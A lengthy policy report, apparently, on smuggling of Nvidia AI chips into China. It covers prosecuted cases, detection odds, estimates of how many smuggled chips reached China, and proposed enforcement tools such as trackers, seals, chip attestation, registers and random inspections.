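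A seller can stop a deal before any chips ship. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly tried to buy servers for China through false customers in Thailand. In October 2023 one man ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. An unnamed company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 more also failed. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 based on evidence from the men's messages, which included a warning not to mention China.

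In a Florida case, investigators stopped two of four shipments. A group allegedly used a company registered as an estate agency, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reports that two shipments containing 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the next two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. The reports don't include how agents learned about the shipments.

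### What gave each shipment away

The table separates the first known lead from evidence that investigators gathered later. Apart from Hsu's guilty plea, the American entries are allegations.

| Case | Goods | First known lead | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, June 2026 | 72 servers | Inspection found a false declaration | Not public |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2026 | 30 servers | Inspection found a false declaration | Suspected link to earlier attempts |
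| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips | For the New Jersey pallets, a logistics company's representative | Undercover visits, export filings, messages |
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Not known | Surveillance video |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Not known | Bank records, emails, packing list |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Not known | Check on the customer's address, payments |
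| Thai false customers | 750 servers ordered | Seller's compliance checks | Messages between the men |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s shipped, two later shipments stopped | Not known | Not public |

No instrument is known to have distinguished smuggled chips from lawful ones in any of these cases. By itself, this is weak evidence that border instruments can't do so, because customs officers seldom use scanners to look for AI chips. Malaysian customs may also have used X-rays without mentioning it. Prosecutors disclose only what they need to, and O'Neill states in his affidavit that it omits some of what he knows. Where the first lead is unknown, an intelligence agency could have provided it.

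The details of the cases are better evidence than the tally. BIS could not name the model of 23 baseboards it had in custody, and the boxes that Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur would have matched their paperwork, so a better scanner would not have solved either problem.

Border inspection is much more likely to catch smugglers who lie about the goods, as the Malaysian syndicate and the Gatekeeper network allegedly did. An officer who opens a box of "adapters" and finds Nvidia chips knows the description is false, even without knowing the final destination. In the scheme that prosecutors attribute to Lui, the lie was about the buyer, so officers in Los Angeles could not have discovered it by opening the boxes.

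The border seizures were also small. The servers from the two Malaysian seizures were worth a total of about $25 million, less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion in goods in the Gatekeeper, Super Micro and Lui cases. A large share of those goods had already left the United States when prosecutors announced the charges.

### Shipments that nobody stopped

These cases include only smuggling that was detected, so they can't show what proportion of smuggled chips governments catch. They probably overrepresent groups that were large, careless or unlucky enough to deal with a cooperative witness.

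Some smuggling also shows up in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth less than $270,000, roughly the price of one AI server.

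C4ADS counted only restricted chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so researchers could find them without an X-ray or an informant. Trade records may help investigators more than the Gatekeeper filings suggest, at least against shippers who describe their goods honestly. Such a search would miss chips shipped as "adapters".

The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that had no Nvidia credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. These records don't necessarily show how the chips crossed the border.

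C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. The group says that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This does not prove that the company diverted any chips. To find out whether it did, investigators would need company records and probably a visit to the data centres.

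C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the amount of diversion. The $13.4 million it identified is about 0.5 per cent of the value that prosecutors attribute to the Super Micro scheme alone, so a great deal is evidently missing from the public record.

### BIS's budget and officers abroad

Checks on buyers and warehouses need staff. *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. That is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and it also pays for policing other goods, from machine tools to parts for Russian missiles.

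Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, according to Gerut. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export-control workforce.

The shortage is most obvious abroad. In recent years BIS has stationed only about a dozen export control officers outside the United States, and in 2023 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers carry out checks like the one that found no customer at the Singapore address. The new funding provides for officers in Taiwan and Finland. More visits would expose more empty offices, but the Super Micro allegations suggest that warehouse visits can fail if inspectors rely on the labels.

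Burnham would rather stop smugglers at the point of sale, and he wants Congress to require closer scrutiny of customers. He argues that export law mainly keeps chips from leaving the country and does little to prevent Chinese companies from buying them inside it. The failed orders for Thailand show that scrutinizing customers can work, but it can also fail. Manufacturers allegedly sold servers to Lui after receiving false documents about the buyers.

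### Rewards for informants

The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report violations. It would require BIS to set up a secure reporting platform and to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Informants whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The bill would also give informants confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

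Under the bill's formula, an informant could receive between $25 million and $76 million in a case as large as the one against Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the company for illegal shipments to China through a Korean subsidiary.

The reward money would come from fines for export violations, so the programme would need no new appropriation. It would probably work best against established companies that can pay fines and whose employees know what is happening. A shell company with a rented desk in Colorado may have no money left by the time BIS fines it. The logistics representative in the Gatekeeper case helped investigators without a reward programme, although a reward might have persuaded somebody to come forward sooner.

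Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to the 22 May 2026 announcement *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The House of Representatives would still need to pass it before it could go to the president for signature.

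## What a missed shipment costs, and finding chips after they arrive

The harm from a missed shipment depends on how much a smuggler needs and whether anyone can find the goods later. Enough uranium for a weapon fits in a suitcase, and its owner can store it in a cellar where no detector is likely to come near it. A large AI cluster, in which thousands of chips work together as one computer, takes many shipments to assemble. It also needs a building, a power supply and cooling, all of which outsiders may notice.

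### How much uranium, and how many chips

The IAEA measures nuclear material in *significant quantities*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against confusing this with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's figures also allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing and manufacturing.

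At 90% enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium, or about a litre and a half of metal. Some experts think much less would be enough for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from NRDC, the group behind the depleted uranium tests, that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities by a factor of about eight, to roughly 3 kilograms of uranium-235 or 1 kilogram of plutonium. The 2.7 kilograms of HEU that police found in Prague in 1994 was about a tenth of a significant quantity by the IAEA's standard, but most of one by NRDC's.

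Nuclear smugglers may still need several trips. A thief who can steal only 100 grams at a time would need more than 250 thefts to collect 25 kilograms of uranium-235. But a group that already has all the material it needs has to cross a border only once.

AI chips have no agreed significant quantity. The largest clusters hold 100,000 chips or more, so suppose a smuggler wants 200,000. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and has not disclosed the model, but if each held eight chips, the shipment contained 576. The smuggler would need about 350 shipments of that size, or 46 flights by cargo planes each carrying about 4,400 chips, the limit Grunewald and Aird calculated.

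Smaller numbers of chips are useful too. In 2022 researchers trained BLOOM, then one of the largest openly available language models, on 384 A100s. A shipment of 576 newer chips could train it faster, or run existing models for many users. The buyer can therefore start using the chips from a single missed shipment straight away, whereas someone with a tenth of the uranium for a bomb can't build one until they get the rest.

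The number of chips that matters also keeps changing, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. A cluster that was among the world's largest in 2024 stands out much less now.

### How small chances of detection add up

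If officers detect each shipment with probability *p*, a shipment gets through with probability 1 − *p*. When the outcomes are independent, all *n* shipments get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that officers detect at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to one shipment, the 46 flights and the 350 smaller shipments. The detection rates in the first column are invented.

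| Chance of detecting each shipment | 1 shipment | 46 shipments | 350 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 91% | more than 99.99% |

Border checks that catch 1% of shipments offer almost no protection against someone bringing in one suitcase of uranium, but they will almost certainly catch at least one shipment from a network that needs 350 shipments of servers. Smugglers can improve their odds by sending fewer, larger loads, but then they lose more each time officers find one.

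However, catching a shipment does not necessarily stop the network. At a detection rate of 1%, officers would seize three or four of the 350 shipments on average. If they learned nothing about who sent them, the network could replace its losses by sending three or four more.

Whether smuggling is worthwhile despite seizures depends on the resale price in China. A smuggler who buys goods for *c*, sells them for *s* and loses a fraction *p* to customs breaks even when *p* = 1 − *c*/*s*, ignoring other costs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one broker's chips with a manufacturer's price of about $180 million and a resale price of $230 million. Customs could have seized about 22% of them before he lost money. For another broker, whose chips went from about $50 million to $103 million, the limit was about half.

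The formula is also less useful when many unrelated smugglers send the shipments. If 350 traders each send one, there is still a 97% chance that officers catch at least one of them, but an arrest would typically expose only one trader and one shipment. The other 349 traders would face the same 1% risk.

The outcomes may not be independent, either. Suppose half of all networks have bribed the right official and face no risk of detection, while the other half face a 2% risk per shipment. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of catching a randomly chosen network over 350 shipments falls from 97% to about 50%, because the networks that bribed the official are never caught.

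Repeated smuggling helps the authorities most when one seizure leads them to the whole network, but even then, many chips may already have been delivered. If each shipment has a 1% chance of being detected, a network has an even chance of reaching its 69th shipment without being caught, having delivered nearly 40,000 chips. If the chance of detection is 5%, that point comes at around the 14th shipment, after about 8,000 chips.

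Exposing a smuggling network doesn't always stop it. Malaysian customs called in a company after the June seizure, but the syndicate that customs suspects was apparently still shipping servers in October. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described eight networks whose members told journalists in mid-2024 about H100 deals worth more than $100 million each. He said the networks were still active afterwards. Talking to a reporter is much less dangerous than being arrested, so this doesn't show that networks survive prosecution. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. This helps investigators count the missing chips, but only after the chips have reached their buyers.

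### Estimates of how many chips get through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have built models from press reports, indictments and online listings. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips that year if they made a concerted effort.

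Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips, so Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, give about 118,000 chips a year. The lowest figures give about 8,000 a year, and the highest give 1.8 million.

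They also considered a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips openly and divert some. The model includes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40%. Grunewald and Fist gave this route only a 20% chance of operating alongside the first in 2024. They acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed, so the model probably understates how hard it is.

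Epoch AI's later estimate covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. A B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, counts as more than two. The total is equivalent to about 466,000 physical chips, or about 810 shipments the size of the June seizure. Epoch AI estimates that these chips provide roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

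Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. For the export end, they added up alleged diversions, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for doubtful or exaggerated claims, and then scaled them up to account for unreported smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist had, and got 700,000. The final figure is a weighted average of random draws from the two models. Because both distributions have a long tail of high values, averaging the draws raises the median.

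The biggest unknown at the export end is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text, but a note gives the upper end as 60%. If everything else stayed the same, assuming 10% instead of 80% would make the estimated total amount of smuggling eight times as large.

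Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose ownership C4ADS examined, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is based on the difference. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

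| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The middle row, in the same unit, comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the 2025 figure from Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of Grunewald and Fist's method. All three would be wrong in the same direction if, for example, many of the advertised sellers had no chips.

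Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on counting sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 85,000 chips at $300,000 a server. Comparing the two countries' records has therefore been more informative than the broad customs codes would suggest. The comparison still can't identify individual shipments, and some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because countries often record goods in transit differently.

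Even the low estimates imply that far more chips reached China than border officers are known to have seized. The value of border checks therefore depends heavily on what investigators can find after the chips arrive.

### The power draw of 115,000 chips

Sastry and colleagues call computing power detectable because a large cluster is hard to hide once it is running. It may occupy a building the size of several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the developer usually needs permits and an agreement with the electricity supplier. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, so an investigator looking for the biggest sites would have had few to check.

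In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, that would use more than 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for one state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the planned chips would draw

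115,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW ≈ 147,000 kW,

or 147 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 average American homes. Cooling, storage and networking would add to this. If they added 30%, the total would be about 190 megawatts. The servers at the Yiwu site alone would need about 103 megawatts.

The operator has to remove the heat from all these servers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that commercial satellites can photograph details less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units. Infrared sensors may reveal the heat from a data centre even when its owner has disguised the building. Investigators could also estimate the number of chips from electricity records, although they might have to get these by spying if the government won't share them. The IAEA already uses satellite pictures to check what states declare about their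 nuclear sites and to plan inspections.

Bloomberg's reporters found the Chinese sites by reading investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Those documents only described plans, and American officials doubted that the developers could get so many restricted chips. The Decoder reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, nevertheless regarded smuggling into China as an established fact. Developers who know that foreigners read their tenders can also stop naming the chips in them.

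### Small sites and ordinary data centres

The other 38 sites in Bloomberg's count would have about 34,500 chips in total, or roughly 900 each. The servers at an average site would draw about 1.2 megawatts, as much as a factory or a large office complex might use. The 72 servers from Kuala Lumpur would need about 0.7 megawatts. An analyst could easily overlook a site that small, especially if the chips were in a data centre that already had other customers.

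Training can use even less power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts BLOOM's consumption at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. The most advanced models use far more, so power records work best for finding the projects governments are likely to worry about most.

Spreading chips across many sites slows training, because chips that train a model together need to exchange data constantly, and this takes longer over long distances. Sastry and colleagues concede that large clusters would become harder to detect if developers found good ways to train across many data centres. Running a finished model is easier to split up, since each site can answer its own users, so smugglers who supply companies that only want to run models have little need for one conspicuous building.

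A government could also try to hide a large site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might put the chips underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build the data centre inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would attract less attention. Each of these methods would complicate construction, and an employee could still reveal the site.

Even when investigators find a data centre, they can't tell from its power use what the computers are doing. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models can produce power readings similar to those of AI training, and that no published study has measured how often this would lead to false accusations. Software can recognise training jobs with 95% accuracy, but it needs data from inside the data centre, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it.

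Satellite pictures also can't show which chips are in a building. Chinese companies use Huawei processors too, and a building full of those would also need power and cooling. Even an investigator who identified an H200 inside would still have to find out how it got there, because some Nvidia chips in China are legal. Buyers imported some before the rules changed, and a limited number of H200s arrived under licence in 2026.

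If missed chips end up in a large cluster, investigators therefore have a good chance of finding the building later, better than their chance of finding a hidden bomb's worth of HEU. But confirming that the building contains smuggled chips usually requires documents, an informant or a visit.

### Inspecting chips inside and outside China

Some smuggled chips are easy to find in China because sellers advertise them. Epoch AI notes that selling them there is legal even when the export broke American law. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, many with photographs. Some were probably fake. Server sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs.

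American officials can do little about such chips. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China, according to Grunewald and Fist. Investigators can use a listing to look for the exporter, and BIS can then cut off that exporter, but it can't retrieve the servers.

They have a better chance while the chips are still in a third country, where BIS or the manufacturer may be able to visit. But a visit only shows where the chips are that day. In one case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a local shell company with its own website, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia came to inspect. The chips stayed there for some weeks before going to China. Once Nvidia's staff had checked the installation, they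 would have needed a second visit, or a signal from the chips themselves, to learn that the chips had left.

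## Seals, tags, hidden trackers and chip registers

Detecting whether chips move after an inspector leaves requires a device that travels with them, a seal that shows whether someone has opened the box, or a record to check them against. Police, nuclear inspectors and warehouses already use such methods, and researchers have proposed adapting several of them to AI chips.

| Method | What it proves | When it works | Who has to cooperate | Status for AI chips |
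|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tracker | Where the tracker is | In transit, until someone finds it or the battery dies | Someone with access to the shipment, but not the buyer | In use on selected shipments |
| Tamper-evident seal | Whether someone has opened a container | Transport and storage | Whoever packs the goods and whoever checks them later | Ordinary security tape only |
| Radio tag | That the tag passed a reader | At warehouses and data-centre doors | Every site with a reader | Available, but not part of export controls |
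| Hardware identity | Which chip is answering | Whenever the chip has power | The manufacturer and the chip's owner | Built into advanced chips |
| Chip register | Who last declared the chip, and where | From factory to disposal | Manufacturers, sellers and owners | Proposed, though some records exist |
| Forensics laboratory | What a seized chip is, and perhaps its origin | After a seizure | Investigators and manufacturers | Proposed |

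### Trackers in server shipments

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). They said the authorities did this only with shipments under investigation. Five other people in the server supply chain also knew about the trackers. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

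A typical tracker works out its position from satellite signals and reports it over a mobile network. Steel blocks both kinds of signal, so a tracker in a shipping container may report nothing for days, until somebody unloads the goods.

BIS usually takes part in these operations, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI. Agents can sometimes install a tracker with administrative approval alone, but a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the data in a criminal case. They may ask a company that isn't a suspect for consent, or install the tracker without the company's knowledge. Dell told Reuters it wasn't aware of any such government initiative. Nvidia denied taking part in one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: 'We don't install secret tracking devices in our products'*.

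Hiding trackers in shipments is a decades-old technique. In 1985 Hughes Aircraft, an American aerospace company, shipped export-controlled equipment. Customs officers with a search warrant intercepted the crate at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. Agents have since tracked other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, in the same way.

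A tracker can show that a shipment went to China when its paperwork listed Malaysia as the destination. But a smuggler who finds the tracker can leave it in a Malaysian warehouse and send the server on. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in the ALX Solutions case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers with H200s.

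Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use trackers or when they began, so nobody outside government can judge how well they work. Adding $500 worth of trackers to a $300,000 AI server would raise its price by less than 0.2%. Tom's Hardware suggests that putting several in every server would cost too much, which may be true of ordinary servers. A better reason to use them sparingly is that smugglers would search every box if they knew each one had a tracker.

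### Seals that show tampering

A tamper-evident seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, an inspector can seal a container of nuclear material, or the hatch to a room, and return years later to check whether anybody has opened it. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

The seals have to be hard to copy, or a thief could break one and replace it. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records each cap's number and internal markings in advance, then checks the cap against those records when an inspector brings it back. A newer version, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, lets inspectors do this check on site with photographs. The agency also uses a fibre-optic seal called COBRA. Closing it cuts some of the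 strands in a cable at random, and light shining through the rest makes a pattern that even the manufacturer can't reproduce.

Seals like these could show that nobody had removed servers from a crate between the factory and the data centre. They would also suit chips in long-term storage, such as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. They are less useful on a running server, because technicians need to open it for repairs.

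Somebody trustworthy also has to check the seal. In the Gatekeeper case, workers taped over the security tape on the boxes. A buyer who is part of the smuggling network won't report a broken seal. The IAEA's seals work because inspectors have the right to return and check them.

### Radio tags

A radio tag transmits a stored number when a nearby reader signals it. The cheapest tags have no battery and draw their power from the reader's signal, which limits their range to about ten metres. Shops and warehouses use them to count stock without opening boxes. Readers at the factory, the airport and the data centre could log each AI server as it passed. The tags would have to go on the outside of the servers because their metal cases block radio signals.

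Simple tags send the same number to every reader, so a smuggler can copy one. More expensive tags contain a secret key and send a different response each time, which makes them much harder to copy. But a smuggler could still peel off the tag and leave it in the warehouse.

### Identities inside the chip

Each advanced AI chip already contains a unique cryptographic key that can be used to prove the chip's identity, a process called attestation (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Unlike a label, this identity is part of the chip and can't be peeled off.

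The proof relies on two linked numbers, called keys. The chip keeps the private key secret, and the manufacturer publishes or records the public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its private key to turn that number into a digital signature. The inspector uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip. The random number is new each time, so an old answer can't be recorded and reused.

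Some chips derive their key from manufacturing differences too small for the factory to control. These differences determine whether each cell in part of the chip's memory settles at 0 or 1 when it powers up. The resulting pattern is almost the same every time on one chip but different on every other, much like the random cut in a COBRA seal. The chip corrects for the few cells that vary and converts the pattern into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. The chip recreates the key whenever it powers up, so a thief who takes the chip apart won't find a stored copy.

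Both kinds of identity need power, so a customs officer can't use them to check chips in a sealed crate. An inspector in a data centre also has to be sure which machine is answering. A fake server could forward the question over the internet to the real chip in China and pass back the reply. The inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network, or might notice it by timing the reply.

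Checking keys takes longer than reading labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first check and attestation for confirmation.

### A forensics laboratory for chips

Police also need to identify chips that smugglers have tried to disguise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (2022) proposes a national network of laboratories, modelled on nuclear forensics, for this and other AI-related investigations.

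Nuclear forensics grew out of thefts of nuclear material from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when an informal group of scientists began developing methods to investigate them. A laboratory can measure the isotopes and impurities in a seized sample and compare them with material of known origin. It can also estimate when the sample was last purified, because decay products build up afterwards at a known rate.

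A chip laboratory could examine a seized processor's circuits and, if the processor still worked, have it authenticate itself. This might have helped BIS with the 23 baseboards it could not identify in the Gatekeeper case. But the article only outlines the idea, without a budget or a tested method. It suggests research on fingerprinting chips from random samples, detecting large training runs from a distance, and recognising AI models by their outputs. Of these, only fingerprinting would apply directly to a seized chip. Identifying a chip would still not reveal who diverted it unless somebody had recorded its owners.

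### A register from factory to disposal

A chip register would keep that record. Sastry and colleagues propose an international one, and The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) summarises how it would work. Each chip would have a unique identifier, producers and sellers would report every transfer, and regular audits would check that the records were accurate. Haydn Belfield, one of the proposal's lead authors, argued that governments already track many economic transactions, so it makes sense to track advanced AI chips too, given how rare and powerful they are.

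The record would begin at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could audit a chip factory's stock, install cameras and interview employees to check that the factory isn't secretly making or distributing chips. The paper rates this as highly feasible within a year.

Each sale would then add an entry to the register. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), sellers would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest registered holder responsible if a chip disappears, which would give every owner a reason to record a sale promptly and check the buyer. Current American law is more lenient. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers aren't liable for what happens after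 a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew the reseller intended to divert them. Ignoring warning signs doesn't protect these companies from liability.

The last entry in the register would record the chip's disposal. Without a check at that point, an owner could declare a working chip broken and sell it. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore calls for verified decommissioning, much as governments require for chemical and nuclear materials.

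Parts of such a register already exist. BIS has export filings and licence applications, which show how many chips a company has received but not how many it still has. Data centres approved as Data Center Validated End Users must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, but most other buyers don't have to keep such logs. Malaysia's permits should give its officials a record of lawful shipments of American AI chips through the country.

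### Random checks on declared chips

Inspectors have to compare the register with the hardware, but they don't need to check every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 100 of them. If an inspector picks 30 chips at random from the register, each has a 90% chance of being there. The chance that all 30 are there is roughly 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

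| Chips missing out of 1,000 | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 79% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 65% | 96% | more than 99.99% |

The chance of detecting missing chips depends mainly on the share that is missing and very little on the size of the site. If 10% of 100,000 chips were missing, 30 checks would still reveal a gap about 96% of the time. If a buyer has sent 90% of its chips to China, two checks would expose it 99% of the time, but a buyer who diverts 1% would usually pass an inspection of 30 chips.

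These figures hold only if the inspector can tell whether each chip is the right one. If replicas like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case fooled the inspector nine times out of ten, only 1% of checks would reveal a missing chip, and the chance of finding a gap in 30 checks would fall from 96% to 26%. If the replicas always worked, that chance would fall to zero. An owner could also present one real chip several times with different stickers. Checking the key inside each chip defeats both tricks, as long as the response comes from the chip itself.

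The inspector also has to choose the chips at short notice. An owner with two weeks to prepare might have time to bring chips back or borrow some from another site.

Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Under Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests, BIS would pick chips from a central register and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Staff would check each chip and send it back, and a missing or late chip would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but that rating is their judgement rather than a test result, and nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls.

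Video inspections would be less disruptive. An auditor could ask employees to carry a camera through the data centre, open a particular rack, or hold up a code to show that the picture is live. Fixed cameras could watch the servers continuously. Software that generates realistic video in real time makes either method easier to fool, so Avellar and Grunewald rate both below an in-person visit.

### Baker's inspection scheme

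Baker describes how inspectors could verify a register covering whole countries. He means the scheme to show that nuclear methods could work for chips and does not recommend it as a policy. States would sign a treaty requiring them to tell an international organisation about every advanced AI chip on their territory and every machine that makes such chips. They would be allowed to keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

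Inspectors would check these declarations at each stage of a chip's life:

- At the factory, instruments on the machines would measure production, and inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of materials. Monitors at the exits would look for undeclared shipments of chips.
- On the road, video cameras would watch the cargo, and GPS devices would track the vehicles.
- At data centres and storage sites, inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the matching chips. They would also examine the chips for signs of tampering.
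- At disposal sites, inspectors or cameras would watch the chips being destroyed. Alternatively, owners could store old chips until they were obsolete.

An operator could claim to have just shipped a missing chip. Baker would therefore require sites to keep chips for a minimum period after arrival, so that inspectors always have enough to check.

Random checks of registered chips would not reveal undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors would count the chips in each server room, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and watch the exits in case somebody moved chips out during the visit. Satellites, purchase records and informants could point to secret data centres elsewhere, which inspectors could then ask to visit.

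Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips and three against tampering, and he tentatively considers the system highly reliable. But most of those layers depend on the same government letting inspectors in, and it can stop doing so. Under New START, one of the nuclear treaties he studied, the United States and Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty after invading Ukraine. BIS doesn't have such access in China, so for export controls, inspections would mainly help to check approved buyers in other countries.

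### Who would pay for the checks

A serious inspection programme would take a lot of work. In 2023 IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. BIS has recently had a dozen or so export control officers abroad. Together they would have about 2,600 working days a year, and chips are only part of their job. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose accrediting private auditors to do much of the work. No such system exists yet, and if companies paid for their own audits, auditors might hesitate to fail a client.

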